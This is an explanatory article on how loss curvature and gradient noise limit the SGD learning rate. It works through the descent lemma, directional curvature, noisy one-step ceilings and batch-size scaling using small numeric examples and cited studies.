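# Curvature and gradient-noise limits on the SGD learning rate, and how well one-step bounds predict training

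## What does it mean for a learning rate to be too large?

Nearly all neural networks are trained with some variant of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). A network's adjustable numbers, called its parameters, form one long vector θ. A loss function L(θ) measures how badly the network does on its training data, and training is a search for parameters that make L small. SGD takes many small steps, and at each one it estimates the direction in which the loss falls fastest and moves θ in that direction. The learning rate, or step size, η is a single number that scales the length of every move.

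Training takes longer than necessary if η is too small, but if η is too large, a step carries θ past the low point of the loss and up the other side, and the loss may rise or even grow without limit. The value of η at which this happens depends on how sharply the loss curves around the current parameters and how much error the estimated direction contains.

### Gradients, noise and curvature

The gradient g is the vector of first derivatives of the loss, one for each parameter. It points in the direction in which the loss increases fastest, so a step moves the parameters the opposite way, from θ to θ − ηg. The length of the step is the learning rate η times the gradient's length ‖g‖, so a fixed learning rate produces long steps where the loss is steep and short ones where it is nearly flat.

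An exact gradient is an average over every training example, which takes too much computation for a large dataset. *Stochastic and Minibatch Gradient Descent*, a chapter of the open textbook Dive into Deep Learning, gives the example of ResNet-50, an image classifier trained for 90 passes over 1.28 million images. At 256 images per step, this takes 450,000 updates. The same number of updates with exact gradients would take 5,000 times as much computation. SGD therefore draws a random mini-batch of B examples at each step, averages their gradients into an estimate ĝ, and subtracts ηĝ from θ.

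The mini-batch gradient is right on average, but any particular mini-batch has some error. The gradient-noise covariance Σ describes this error for a single example. Its diagonal entries are the variances of the gradient components, and its off-diagonal entries are the covariances between errors in different components. Averaging B independent examples divides Σ by B, as *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (2026) shows, because the covariance of the average is 1/B² times the sum of B identical covariances. The trace of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries, so tr(Σ)/B is the expected squared length of the mini-batch's error. Dividing by ‖g‖² gives the noise ratio, tr(Σ)/(B‖g‖²). For example, with ‖g‖² = 1 and tr(Σ) = 1,000, a mini-batch of 250 has a noise ratio of 4, so the error is typically twice as long as the gradient.

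Curvature enters through second derivatives. The Hessian H is the matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the second derivative of the loss with respect to parameters i and j. Together with the gradient it gives a local quadratic model of the loss, which for a small move Δ reads

L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀHΔ.

The second term comes from the slope and the last from the curvature. On a bowl-shaped quadratic, the surfaces of equal loss are ellipsoids whose axes are the eigenvectors of H. The eigenvalue λ for each axis is the curvature along it. A large eigenvalue means the loss rises steeply along its axis, and a small one means the loss is nearly flat. A negative eigenvalue means the loss curves downward, as it does along one axis of a saddle.

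Theory about learning rates often uses three summaries of the eigenvalues of the Hessian H. The sharpness, λ_max, is the largest eigenvalue. The trace, tr(H), is the sum of all the eigenvalues and measures total curvature. The condition number, κ, is the largest relevant eigenvalue divided by the smallest. When κ is large, the problem is ill-conditioned and the loss surface resembles a long, narrow valley. Neural networks are ill-conditioned, and Dive into Deep Learning's *Landscapes and Gradient Descent* describes the typical pattern as many eigenvalues near zero and a few large positive outliers. It also notes that a network with a billion parameters has a Hessian with 10¹⁸ entries, which is too many to store, so λ_max for a real network has to be computed without forming H.

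### A parabola with one parameter

Most of this machinery disappears when there is only one parameter and no noise. Take the loss L = ½λx² with curvature λ = 20. Its minimum is at x = 0 and its gradient is λx, so one step replaces x by

x − ηλx = (1 − ηλ)x.

Every step multiplies x by the same number, 1 − ηλ, and after t steps the starting value has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ᵗ. The learning rate matters only through this multiplier. Starting from x = 1, where the loss is 10, three rates give three kinds of behaviour:

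| Learning rate η | Multiplier 1 − ηλ | Loss after 1 step | Loss after 10 steps | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 0.2 | 0.4 | about 10⁻¹³ | smooth convergence |
| 0.09 | −0.8 | 6.4 | 0.115 | damped oscillation |
| 0.11 | −1.2 | 14.4 | 383 | divergence |

At a learning rate of 0.04, the parameter approaches the minimum at zero from one side. At 0.09, it overshoots the minimum on every step but ends each step 20% closer to it, so the run still converges, though more slowly. Overshooting alone therefore doesn't mean the learning rate is too large. At 0.11, the parameter ends each step 20% further from the minimum, so the run diverges.

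The best learning rate for this parabola is 1/λ = 0.05, which makes the multiplier zero and reaches the minimum in one step. LeCun, Simard and Pearlmutter, in *Automatic Learning Rate Maximization by On-Line Estimation of the Hessian's Eigenvectors*, trace this fact to Newton and add that any rate more than twice the best one causes divergence. Here that limit is 2/λ = 0.1. At exactly 0.1 the multiplier is −1, so the parameter alternates between 1 and −1 forever and the loss stays at 10.

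A learning rate is large or small only relative to the curvature of the loss. If the limit on the learning rate is 0.1, multiplying the loss by ten multiplies its curvature by ten and lowers the limit to 0.01. Gradient descent with a learning rate ten times smaller then visits exactly the same points as before.

### Two meanings that the parabola cannot separate

A learning rate can be too large for a single step, meaning that the update raises the expected loss, averaged over the random choice of mini-batch. The rate above which this happens is called the one-step ceiling. A learning rate can also be too large for repeated steps, meaning that the iterates (the successive values of θ) grow without limit when the curvature stays fixed. The rate above which this happens is called the stability threshold.

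On the parabola, the learning rate above which the next step raises the loss and the rate above which training diverges are both 2/λ. Each step multiplies x by 1 − ηλ and the loss by (1 − ηλ)². If |1 − ηλ| > 1, the loss rises at every step and x diverges. If |1 − ηλ| < 1, the loss falls at every step. You can therefore tell from one step whether training will diverge. Real training has many directions, noisy gradients and curvature that changes along the way, and any one of these is enough to make the two thresholds differ.

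With more than one direction, a run can be diverging while its loss still falls. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, illustrate divergence with a two-parameter quadratic whose curvatures are 20 and 1. At η = 0.09 both coordinates shrink. At η = 0.11 the flat coordinate still shrinks, by a factor of 0.89 a step, but the steep one grows by a factor of 1.2, so the loss eventually diverges. How soon the loss starts to rise depends on the starting point. If the run begins 1 unit from the minimum along the flat direction and only 0.01 units along the steep one, the loss falls on each of the first ten steps, from 0.501 to 0.087, because it decreases more along the flat direction than it increases along the steep one. It rises on the eleventh step and keeps rising, so checking only whether each step lowers the loss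 would not reveal the divergence during the first ten steps.

A falling loss can also hide this instability in neural networks. Cohen and colleagues trained a small image classifier with exact gradients at η = 0.01 and tracked it from the moment its sharpness crossed 2/η = 200. The parameters began to swing more and more widely along the direction of greatest curvature, but the loss kept falling smoothly for about 215 steps, until the swings were large enough to make it spike.

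Noise produces the opposite mismatch, in which the next step raises the loss but the run is in no danger of diverging. At the exact bottom of the parabola, the true gradient is zero but a mini-batch gradient generally is not, so a step at any positive rate moves the parameter uphill, and the one-step ceiling is zero. Still, at η = 0.04 each later step removes four fifths of the accumulated displacement, so the parameter only jitters in a small region around the minimum. Emmanouilidis, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SGD with Large Learning Rates*, make the general point that a single noisy update need not lower the loss even when the rate is within the classical stable range.

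It is not obvious that every step should lower the loss. In *An SGD Progress Theorem*, McAllester (2017) proves that SGD with a large enough batch and a small enough learning rate will lower the loss with high probability, but cautions at the end that guaranteed progress is probably the wrong goal if SGD works best as a kind of random exploration.

A network's loss also differs from a parabola in that its Hessian changes as θ moves. In one experiment, Cohen and colleagues trained a VGG, a standard image network, with steps so small that the learning rate did not limit its sharpness, λ_max, which rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6. The limit 2/λ_max therefore fell from about 0.32 to 0.0009, so a ceiling measured at the start would have been about 350 times too high at the peak.

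At ordinary learning rates the curvature does not climb that far, because it depends on the learning rate. *Dive into Deep Learning* demonstrates this with a 25-parameter network, small enough for exact computation, that learns a sine curve by full-batch gradient descent. From ten random starts, the runs at η = 0.4 all ended with a sharpness very close to 5, which is 2/0.4. From the same starts, most of the runs at η = 0.25 ended close to 8, which is 2/0.25. In the runs that reached the limit, the loss typically rose on about half of the last thousand steps, so the rate was too large on those steps by the one-step standard. Yet the runs did not diverge, and their final losses were tiny. *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) attributes this to the oscillation, which pushes the parameters towards places where the loss curves less.

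### What a ceiling would be good for

The most direct use of these limits is to choose a learning rate without a search. The usual method is to train several times at different rates and keep the best, which takes a lot of compute when each run is long. In the early 1990s, LeCun and colleagues proposed computing the rate from an estimate of λ_max instead. On two small networks that read handwritten digits, the computed rate was very close to the best one found by trying many, and the estimate needed only a few hundred training examples. Noise measurements might save effort in a similar way. The *OpenGNS* (2026) dataset records the gradient noise scale, which is roughly the batch size at which the noise is as strong as the gradient. At the same training loss, this quantity is about the same for small and large versions of a model, so measurements on a small model could guide the choice of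 rate and batch size for a large one.

A ceiling could also help diagnose loss spikes, the sudden jumps that interrupt an otherwise smooth training curve. *COPUS* (2026) reports that PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, had roughly 20 spikes during training. Each time, engineers restarted from a checkpoint about 100 steps earlier and skipped the batch that had set off the spike. The team that trained OPT, another large model, lowered the learning rate before restarting. Skipping a batch makes sense if bad data caused the spike, while lowering the learning rate makes sense if the step was too large. A measured ceiling would be evidence about which cause is right. The gradient norm is easy to monitor, but *K2-Horizon* (2026), whose largest model has 375 billion parameters, found that it gives little warning of a spike.

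Curvature looks more promising. In a language model of 187 million parameters, *Adaptive Preconditioners Trigger Loss Spikes in Adam* (2025) found that the curvature along the gradient passed 2/η as a spike began. That run used Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of its recent gradient sizes, and the curvature was measured after this rescaling. Adam's effective step can therefore cross the limit while the learning rate η stays fixed. *COPUS* describes a case where the batch size and learning rate increased together but the running average lagged behind, so the effective step exceeded the stability threshold for a few steps and the loss spiked.

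The third use concerns batch size. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026), a report on the software that trains the Olmo language models, describes how the local quadratic model predicts the best learning rate for a single SGD step will change with batch size. While the batch is small, the best rate grows in proportion to it, because a larger batch gives a less noisy gradient. Once noise matters little, the best rate levels off at a value that curvature alone determines, and increasing the batch further has almost no benefit. Someone who doubles the rate with every doubling of the batch will therefore eventually overshoot.

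For Adam, the learning rate is commonly scaled more slowly, with the square root of the batch size, so a batch four times as large gets twice the rate. When the Olmo developers used this rule while enlarging the batch in stages during a run, the loss curve changed visibly at the later increases. In their internal tuning, an exponent of 0.53 instead of 0.5 made the transitions smoother. With that exponent, a fourfold increase in batch size multiplies the rate by about 2.08.

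## How does curvature limit a step when the gradient is exact?

Suppose each batch contains the whole training set, so every step uses the true gradient g and noise plays no part. Curvature alone then limits the learning rate, and the limit follows from the local quadratic model. Putting the move Δ = −ηg into that model gives the change in loss over one step:

L(θ − ηg) − L(θ) ≈ −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg.

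The gradient contributes −η‖g‖² to the change in loss, and curvature contributes ½η²gᵀHg. If gᵀHg is positive, the curvature term raises the loss. Because it grows as η² while the gradient term grows only as η, a small enough learning rate lowers the loss and a large enough one raises it.

### The descent lemma and 2/λ_max

A limit that holds for every gradient direction needs the largest value gᵀHg can take. Split g into its components along the eigenvectors of H, and write cᵢ for the component along the eigenvector with eigenvalue λᵢ. Then ‖g‖² is the sum of the cᵢ², and gᵀHg is the sum of the λᵢcᵢ². No λᵢ is larger than λ_max, so gᵀHg is at most λ_max‖g‖². The change in loss therefore obeys

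L(θ − ηg) − L(θ) ≤ −η(1 − ηλ_max/2)‖g‖².

The right-hand side is negative for every η between 0 and 2/λ_max, so within the quadratic model any such rate lowers the loss, whichever way the gradient points. The guaranteed decrease is largest at η = 1/λ_max, where it equals ‖g‖²/(2λ_max). Both rates match those for the one-parameter parabola.

This inequality is a local version of the descent lemma. The textbook version involves no approximation, but it needs a stronger assumption: the gradient may not change by more than β times the distance between any two points, for some fixed number β. Such a loss is β-smooth, and β is its global smoothness constant. *Acceleration Methods* (2021) proves that a β-smooth loss always satisfies

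L(θ + Δ) ≤ L(θ) + gᵀΔ + (β/2)‖Δ‖².

The proof adds up the slope along the straight path from θ to θ + Δ. A fraction τ of the way along, the gradient differs from g by at most βτ‖Δ‖, and summing these differences over the path gives at most (β/2)‖Δ‖². With Δ = −ηg, this becomes the inequality above with β in place of λ_max, so every rate below 2/β lowers the loss. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) point out in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* that a vast body of theory on gradient descent and SGD relies on this condition.

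### The exact threshold uses the curvature along the gradient

Replacing gᵀHg with λ_max‖g‖² discards the direction of the gradient. Keeping gᵀHg and asking when the gain equals the cost gives the exact threshold on a quadratic:

η = 2‖g‖²/gᵀHg.

With an exact gradient, the one-step ceiling on the learning rate is 2 divided by the directional curvature, gᵀHg/‖g‖². In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) write the directional curvature as an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the gradient's squared components cᵢ² along the eigenvectors. This average cannot exceed the largest eigenvalue, λ_max, so the ceiling is never below 2/λ_max. The two are equal only when the gradient lies entirely along directions of greatest curvature.

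*Stepping on the Edge* (Roulet, Agarwala and colleagues, 2024) calls this threshold, 2‖g‖²/gᵀHg, the "on edge" rate. Half of it, ‖g‖²/gᵀHg, is the classical Cauchy step size, which gives the largest decrease in the quadratic model. If gᵀHg is zero or negative, the model sets no upper limit on the learning rate, because the curvature term never raises the predicted loss. For an optimizer that moves by −ηu instead of −ηg, as momentum methods and Adam do, the same calculation gives a threshold of 2gᵀu/uᵀHu, provided that gᵀu and uᵀHu are both positive.

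The gap between the two limits can be large in networks. Kalra and colleagues trained small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small labelled photographs. With full batches, λ_max rose steadily towards 2/η, but the directional curvature stayed nearly constant early in training and then jumped to the same level. During that early period, 2/λ_max fell while the learning rate above which the next step would have raised the loss hardly changed. The paper also cites earlier experiments by Kalra and Barkeshli in which the measured limit reached 40/λ_max, 20 times the classical limit.

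Larger steps can also speed up convergence over a whole run. In *Directional Smoothness and Gradient Methods*, Mishkin, Khaled and colleagues (2024) ran gradient descent for 20,000 steps on 20 random quadratics whose largest curvature was 1,000. They compared a fixed rate of 1/1,000 with rates reset at every step according to the curvature along the path. The adaptive rates began above 2/1,000, settled towards it, and converged significantly faster than the fixed rate.

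### What each measure of curvature guarantees

Discussions of the "2/L rule", where L is the usual textbook symbol for β, often mix up three different numbers.

| Quantity | What it describes | What a learning rate below 2 divided by it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Global smoothness constant, β | the greatest curvature anywhere | every step from every point lowers the loss |
| Sharpness, λ_max | the steepest-curving direction at the current point | the next step lowers the loss in the quadratic model, whatever the gradient's direction |
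| Directional curvature, gᵀHg/‖g‖² | the gradient's own direction at the current point | the next step lowers the loss in the quadratic model, for this gradient only |

When β exists, it is at least as large as λ_max, which is at least as large as the directional curvature. The limit based on β is therefore the lowest, and it comes with the strongest guarantee. *Optimization for deep learning* (2019) states the classical theorem that the gradient converges to zero if the learning rate is constant and below 2/β and the loss is bounded below. It adds that a neural network's loss has no global β, so the theorem doesn't apply.

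Even a network with two weights can have a loss whose curvature has no upper bound. Ahn and colleagues use one whose loss is (θ₁θ₂)². At θ₂ = 0, the curvature in the θ₂ direction is 2θ₁², which is 2 when θ₁ = 1, 20,000 when θ₁ = 100, and grows without limit as θ₁ increases.

Deeper networks behave similarly. In *Convergence Guarantees of Gradient Descent for Neural Networks via Generalized Lipschitz Smoothness*, Mu and Klabjan (2026) replace the smoothness constant with a polynomial in the sizes of the parameters at the two points where gradients are compared. For a feedforward network with n layers and smooth activation functions, the polynomial has degree 2n − 2, which is 2 for two layers and 18 for ten. They prove that the loss falls at each step, provided the learning rate is small enough relative to the current parameters and loss.

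Smoothness bounds can also fail for networks with ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. *Why Smooth Stability Assumptions Fail for ReLU Learning* (2025) analyses a single unit trained on a single example. The gradient is zero while the unit's input is negative and jumps to a fixed nonzero value when the input turns positive. Points on either side of the boundary can be arbitrarily close, so no finite β bounds the change in gradient by β times the distance between them. The loss is smooth on each side, so a Hessian computed there does not reveal a boundary that the next step may cross.

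### Curvature has to stay similar along the whole step

Because β is unavailable, applying the rule to a network requires λ_max or the directional curvature at the current point, but the curvature may be different where the step ends.

The one-parameter loss L = eˣ − x has its minimum at x = 0. At a starting point of x = −3, the gradient is about −0.95 and the curvature is only 0.05. With one parameter, λ_max and the directional curvature are equal, so both limits are about 40. But a step at η = 10, a quarter of that limit, moves x to 6.5 and raises the loss from 3.05 to about 660. The step lowers the loss only if η is below about 4.8. Both limits are too high because they use the curvature at x = −3, which grows quickly as x increases.

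An exact formula shows which curvature matters. Chen, Peng and colleagues, in *On the Unstable Convergence Regime of Gradient Descent*, start from a Taylor expansion that keeps the remainder as an integral:

L(θ − ηg) − L(θ) = −η‖g‖² + η² ∫₀¹ (1 − s) gᵀH(θ − sηg)g ds.

Here s runs from 0 at the start of the step to 1 at its end. The formula matches the quadratic model except that it uses a weighted average of the curvature over the whole step instead of the curvature at the start. The weight 1 − s is largest at the start, and the first half of the step receives three quarters of the total weight. Ahn and colleagues use an equivalent formula to show that if a step raises the loss, λ_max must have reached at least 2/η somewhere along the step. Keeping λ_max below 2/η along the entire step therefore guarantees descent.

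How far a measurement at one point can mislead depends on how fast the Hessian changes. Suppose the Hessian changes by at most ρ per unit of distance. *Unified Convergence Theory of Stochastic and Variance-Reduced Cubic Newton Methods* (2023) gives the standard result that the quadratic model is then wrong by at most (ρ/6)‖Δ‖³. For a gradient step, this means

L(θ − ηg) − L(θ) ≤ −η‖g‖² + ½η²gᵀHg + (ρ/6)η³‖g‖³.

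If c is the directional curvature, the cubic term is ρη‖g‖/(3c) times as large as the curvature term. The step has length η‖g‖, so curvature can change by at most ρη‖g‖ over it. A ceiling computed at the starting point is therefore reliable when this change is small compared with c, but not when the step is long or the starting point is unusually flat.

The cubic term also limits the guaranteed rate where the quadratic model sets no limit. If c is zero, the inequality guarantees descent only for η below √(6/(ρ‖g‖)). Tupitsa (2025), in *CaCuTe*, builds an optimizer around this case. When the curvature along the gradient is small enough, the optimizer uses the rate √(2/(ρ‖g‖)), which maximizes the guaranteed decrease at c = 0. Otherwise, it sets the rate from that curvature.

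In small networks, the curvature seems to change little over a single step. Ahn and colleagues trained a fully connected network with two hidden layers on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, with full batches and η = 2/60. Every fifth iteration, they computed the average curvature from the start of the step to each of 100 points along it. The values varied so little that the one for the full step predicted the change in loss well. Kalra and colleagues likewise found that the directional curvature at the start of a step closely tracked the learning-rate limit they measured by trying different rates, though they call their networks a simplistic setting.

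A cubic term that is negligible over one step can still matter over hundreds. In their paper on central flows, Cohen and colleagues need a third-order expansion to explain why networks can train with λ_max close to 2/η without diverging.

### Seven good steps before divergence

On a quadratic loss, the Hessian never changes and the cubic term is zero, so the one-step ceiling is exact. But as the quadratic with curvatures 20 and 1 showed, a run can diverge while its loss still falls. Making the flat direction ten times flatter shows how far apart the ceiling and 2/λ_max can be. Take

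L = ½(20x² + 0.1y²),

whose curvature is 20 along x and 0.1 along y. Start at x = 0.001, y = 10, almost exactly above the floor of the steep valley. The gradient is (0.02, 1), so ‖g‖² = 1.0004 and gᵀHg = 20 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.108. The one-step ceiling is 2 × 1.0004/0.108, or about 18.5. The limit from λ_max is 2/20 = 0.1, which is 185 times lower.

Suppose gradient descent runs at η = 0.15, which is above 2/λ_max = 0.1 and far below the ceiling. Each step multiplies x by 1 − 0.15 × 20 = −2 and y by 1 − 0.15 × 0.1 = 0.985. The last column gives the ceiling recomputed at each new point.

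| Steps taken | x | y | Loss | One-step ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | 10.000 | 5.000 | 18.5 |
| 1 | −0.002 | 9.850 | 4.851 | 15.1 |
| 2 | 0.004 | 9.702 | 4.707 | 8.53 |
| 3 | −0.008 | 9.557 | 4.567 | 3.11 |
| 4 | 0.016 | 9.413 | 4.433 | 0.925 |
| 5 | −0.032 | 9.272 | 4.309 | 0.307 |
| 6 | 0.064 | 9.133 | 4.212 | 0.151 |
| 7 | −0.128 | 8.996 | 4.210 | 0.112 |
| 8 | 0.256 | 8.861 | 4.581 | 0.103 |
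| 9 | −0.512 | 8.728 | 6.431 | 0.101 |
| 10 | 1.024 | 8.597 | 14.181 | 0.100 |

The loss falls on each of the first seven steps, though only by about 0.001 on the seventh, and rises on every step after that. Meanwhile, x doubles in size on every step. The ceiling correctly predicts whether each step will lower the loss. It is still just above 0.15 after six steps and falls to 0.112 after seven. But it doesn't predict a rise until x is already 128 times its starting size.

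The ceiling drops sharply because the gradient turns, even though the Hessian stays the same. At the start the gradient points almost entirely along the flat direction, so the directional curvature is 0.108. As x grows, the gradient turns towards the steep direction, and after seven steps the directional curvature is 17.8. Only a start at exactly x = 0 avoids this, and Cohen and colleagues note that a random starting point has zero probability of landing there.

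A learning rate that does not increase the loss on one step can increase it greatly on the next. At the ceiling, η ≈ 18.5, the loss after one step is unchanged at 5.000, as the formula predicts. After a second step at the same rate, it is about 186,000.

A learning rate below 2/λ_max is therefore sufficient for a single step to lower the loss on a quadratic, but not necessary, since the first seven steps lowered the loss at a learning rate 50% above that threshold. The threshold is a much stricter limit over a long run, because gradient descent on a quadratic with only positive curvatures diverges exactly when some curvature exceeds 2/η, as Ahn and colleagues note. At learning rates below 2/λ_max = 0.1, every step in this example lowers the loss and the run converges, but the flat direction makes it slow. At η = 1/λ_max = 0.05, the first step removes the whole error in x, but each step shrinks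 y by only 0.5%, so it takes about 460 steps to reduce the loss from 5 to 0.05.

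## How much does gradient noise lower the one-step ceiling?

Errors in the mini-batch gradient add random movement to each SGD step. On average, this movement doesn't lower the loss along the slope, but it raises the loss in directions where the loss curves upwards. The one-step ceiling is therefore usually lower for SGD than for gradient descent with exact gradients. The difference depends on the size of the noise, the batch size, and the curvature in the directions of the noise.

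### The expected change over one noisy step

Write the mini-batch gradient as ĝ = g + e, where e is its error. Over the random choice of mini-batch, e averages to zero and has covariance Σ/B. Putting the move −ηĝ into the quadratic model gives

L(θ − ηĝ) − L(θ) ≈ −ηgᵀĝ + ½η²ĝᵀHĝ.

Now average each term over mini-batches. In the first, gᵀĝ averages to ‖g‖², so noise leaves the expected gain from the slope unchanged. The second expands into three pieces:

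ĝᵀHĝ = gᵀHg + 2gᵀHe + eᵀHe.

The middle piece averages to zero because e does. The last piece doesn't, because an error and its exact opposite contribute the same amount. It is a sum of terms Hᵢⱼeᵢeⱼ, and eᵢeⱼ averages to Σᵢⱼ/B, so the whole sum averages to tr(HΣ)/B. The expected change in loss is therefore

E[L(θ − ηĝ)] − L(θ) ≈ −η‖g‖² + ½η²(gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B).

McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, derive the same expression. The factor 1/B applies when the examples in a batch are drawn independently. For batches drawn without replacement from N examples, they give the factor as 1/B − 1/N, which is zero when the batch is the whole dataset.

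tr(HΣ) weights the noise by curvature. It is the sum of the λᵢsᵢ, where λᵢ is the Hessian's i-th eigenvalue and sᵢ is the variance of single-example gradients along the corresponding eigenvector. Noise raises the expected loss a lot along directions where the loss curves sharply upwards and has almost no effect along flat ones. Where the loss curves downwards, noise lowers the expected loss, so a negative tr(HΣ) would raise the ceiling. Near the bottom of a bowl, no eigenvalue is negative, so noise can lower the ceiling but not raise it.

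Setting the expected change to zero and solving for η gives the one-step ceiling:

η = 2‖g‖² / (gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B).

The formula holds when the denominator is positive. Otherwise, the model gives no upper limit on the learning rate. As B grows, the noise term shrinks toward zero and the ceiling approaches its exact-gradient value, 2‖g‖²/gᵀHg.

### A lower limit from λ_max and the noise ratio

The exact formula depends on curvature along the gradient and along the noise. Two inequalities replace both with λ_max:

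- gᵀHg ≤ λ_max‖g‖², as with exact gradients.
- tr(HΣ) ≤ λ_max tr(Σ), because no λᵢ exceeds λ_max and no variance sᵢ is negative.

Together they show that the denominator is at most λ_max(‖g‖² + tr(Σ)/B). Provided λ_max is positive, the one-step ceiling is therefore at least

(2/λ_max) / (1 + tr(Σ)/(B‖g‖²)).

The worst-case one-step ceiling is the noise-free limit, 2/λ_max, divided by one plus the noise ratio. Any lower learning rate reduces the expected loss in the quadratic model. The worst-case ceiling equals the exact ceiling only when the gradient and the noise both lie entirely along directions of greatest curvature.

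Take λ_max = 20, ‖g‖² = 1, tr(Σ) = 400, gᵀHg = 2 and tr(HΣ) = 800.

| Batch size B | Noise ratio | Worst-case ceiling | Exact one-step ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.0024 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 4 | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| 400 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.096 | 0.96 |
| exact gradient | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |

The exact ceiling is ten times the worst-case one in every row because the curvature along the gradient and the average curvature along the noise (800/400) are both 2, a tenth of λ_max. If all the noise lay in the steepest directions, tr(HΣ) would be 8,000, and the exact ceiling at B = 100 would drop from 0.2 to 0.024, only just above the worst case. At B = 10,000 it would still be 0.71, since a batch that large averages away most of the noise.

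### The best rate for a single step

As a function of η, the expected change in loss is a parabola. It is zero at η = 0 and again at the ceiling, so its lowest point is halfway between. The rate that lowers the expected loss most in one step is therefore half the ceiling:

η = ‖g‖² / (gᵀHg + tr(HΣ)/B).

In the example with B = 100, this rate is 0.1 and the expected loss falls by 0.05. At a rate of 0.2, the expected loss doesn't fall.

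Schaul, Zhang and LeCun (2013), in *No More Pesky Learning Rates*, turned this calculation into a learning rate that adapts during training. They start from a one-parameter problem in which every example contributes a parabola of the same curvature h, but the minima of these parabolas are scattered with variance s² around the overall minimum. At a distance d from the overall minimum, the best rate for the next step with one example is

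η = (1/h) · d² / (d² + s²).

Far from the minimum, the best rate with gradient noise is close to the noise-free best rate, 1/h. It falls to half of 1/h at d = s and to about 1% of 1/h at d = s/10. They also derive a safe value of (1/λ_max) · ‖g‖²/E‖ĝ‖² for many parameters that share one rate. Since E‖ĝ‖² = ‖g‖² + tr(Σ)/B, this value is exactly half the worst-case ceiling.

The rate falls near a minimum without a preset schedule, and it can rise again. Schaul and colleagues show this on a noisy parabola whose minimum jumps every 300 steps. Between jumps the rate decays roughly as one over the number of steps, and it climbs again soon after each jump. They prove that SGD with the ideal rate converges on the quadratic model. However, the rule is greedy, and the best rate for the next step can be a poor choice for a long run.

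### Why the ceiling grows with the batch and then stops

Dividing the top and bottom of the exact formula by gᵀHg separates the effect of batch size:

ceiling = (2‖g‖²/gᵀHg) / (1 + B₀/B), where B₀ = tr(HΣ)/gᵀHg.

McCandlish and colleagues call B₀ the noise scale, and in the example it is 400. When B is far below B₀, the noise term dominates the denominator, so doubling the batch nearly doubles the ceiling. When B is far above B₀, the curvature along the true gradient dominates and the ceiling levels off. The Olmo developers reported the same leveling off for the best rate. At B = B₀, the ceiling is half its maximum.

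The largest expected decrease in loss per step follows the same curve. In the example, it is 0.006 at B = 10, 0.05 at B = 100 and 0.24 at B = 10,000. Going from 10 to 100 examples multiplies the decrease by 8.2 for ten times the computation, while going from 100 to 10,000 multiplies it by 4.8 for a hundred times the computation.

If the curvature is equal in every direction, B₀ reduces to tr(Σ)/‖g‖². McCandlish and colleagues mostly measured this simpler quantity because it doesn't involve the Hessian. They trained models at many batch sizes and searched for the best constant rate at each. For a classifier of house-number photographs trained with SGD, the best rate rose in proportion to the batch size and then levelled off, as the formula predicts. These were the best rates for whole runs, so the result supports the predicted shape of the curve but doesn't show that the one-step formula gives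 the right value.

They also compared the simpler noise scale with the critical batch size, above which full training runs began to waste computation. Across their tasks, the noise scale was within about a factor of ten of the critical batch size, which ranged from 20 to over 10 million. On the house-number task, the full B₀ with the Hessian predicted it better. The critical batch size typically grew tenfold or more during a run, so a batch large enough to make gradient noise minor early in training may be much too small later.

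Other derivations reach a similar curve from different starting points. Granziol, Zohren and Roberts (2020), in *Learning Rates as a Function of Batch Size*, look at noise in the curvature instead of the gradient. They show that the largest eigenvalue of a mini-batch's Hessian exceeds that of the full Hessian by an amount proportional to the variance of the Hessian divided by B. A larger batch lowers the eigenvalue until the full-data value dominates, so the largest usable rate rises linearly with B and then levels off. They checked this on a VGG network by scaling up the largest rate that trained without divergence at B = 128. The network failed to train under rules that prescribed still higher rates. Lee and Jang, in *A New Characterization of the Edge of Stability*, propose a "Linear and Saturation Scaling Rule" based on how tightly the mini-batch gradients concentrate.

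### Why the ceiling falls to zero near a minimum

On the noisy parabola, the ceiling was zero at the minimum. Near any minimum where single-example gradients still differ, the ceiling is approximately 2B‖g‖²/tr(HΣ), so it shrinks in proportion to the squared gradient norm.

Suppose the parameters in the example move ten times closer to the minimum along a straight line, with H and Σ unchanged. Then ‖g‖² falls to 0.01 and gᵀHg to 0.02. The exact-gradient ceiling stays at 1, but with B = 100 the noisy ceiling falls from 0.2 to 0.0025. Moving ten times closer again lowers the noisy ceiling to 0.000025.

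SGD at a fixed rate cannot keep lowering the expected loss at every step. It settles where the average decrease in loss from the slope equals the average increase from curvature, so that η‖g‖² = ½η²E[ĝᵀHĝ]. At that point E[ĝᵀHĝ]/‖g‖² equals 2/η, which means the one-step ceiling, 2‖g‖²/E[ĝᵀHĝ], has fallen to the rate in use. Andreyev and Beneventano (2024), in *Edge of Stochastic Stability*, track this ratio on a one-parameter quadratic built from random data points. The ratio stayed near 2/η at each of the rates they tried, but the loss diverged only after η passed 2/λ_max.

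They also found that the ratio was near 2/η for most of the training of a small image network. This fits an earlier observation by Cohen and colleagues that SGD updates sometimes raise and sometimes lower the expected training loss, although a smaller learning rate or a larger batch would have lowered it consistently.

When one setting of the parameters fits every example, the ceiling need not fall to zero near the minimum, because the gradient noise vanishes there along with the gradient. Take a model with one weight w that predicts wx, and two training examples, x = 1 and x = 3, both with target 0. With the loss ½(wx)², the single-example gradients are w and 9w, so their mean is 5w and their variance is 16w². With one example per step, the ratio of the variance to the squared mean gradient is 16/25 = 0.64 at every w except the minimum, w = 0. The curvature is 5, so noise lowers the ceiling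 from 2/5 = 0.4 to 0.4/1.64, or about 0.24, however close w is to the minimum.

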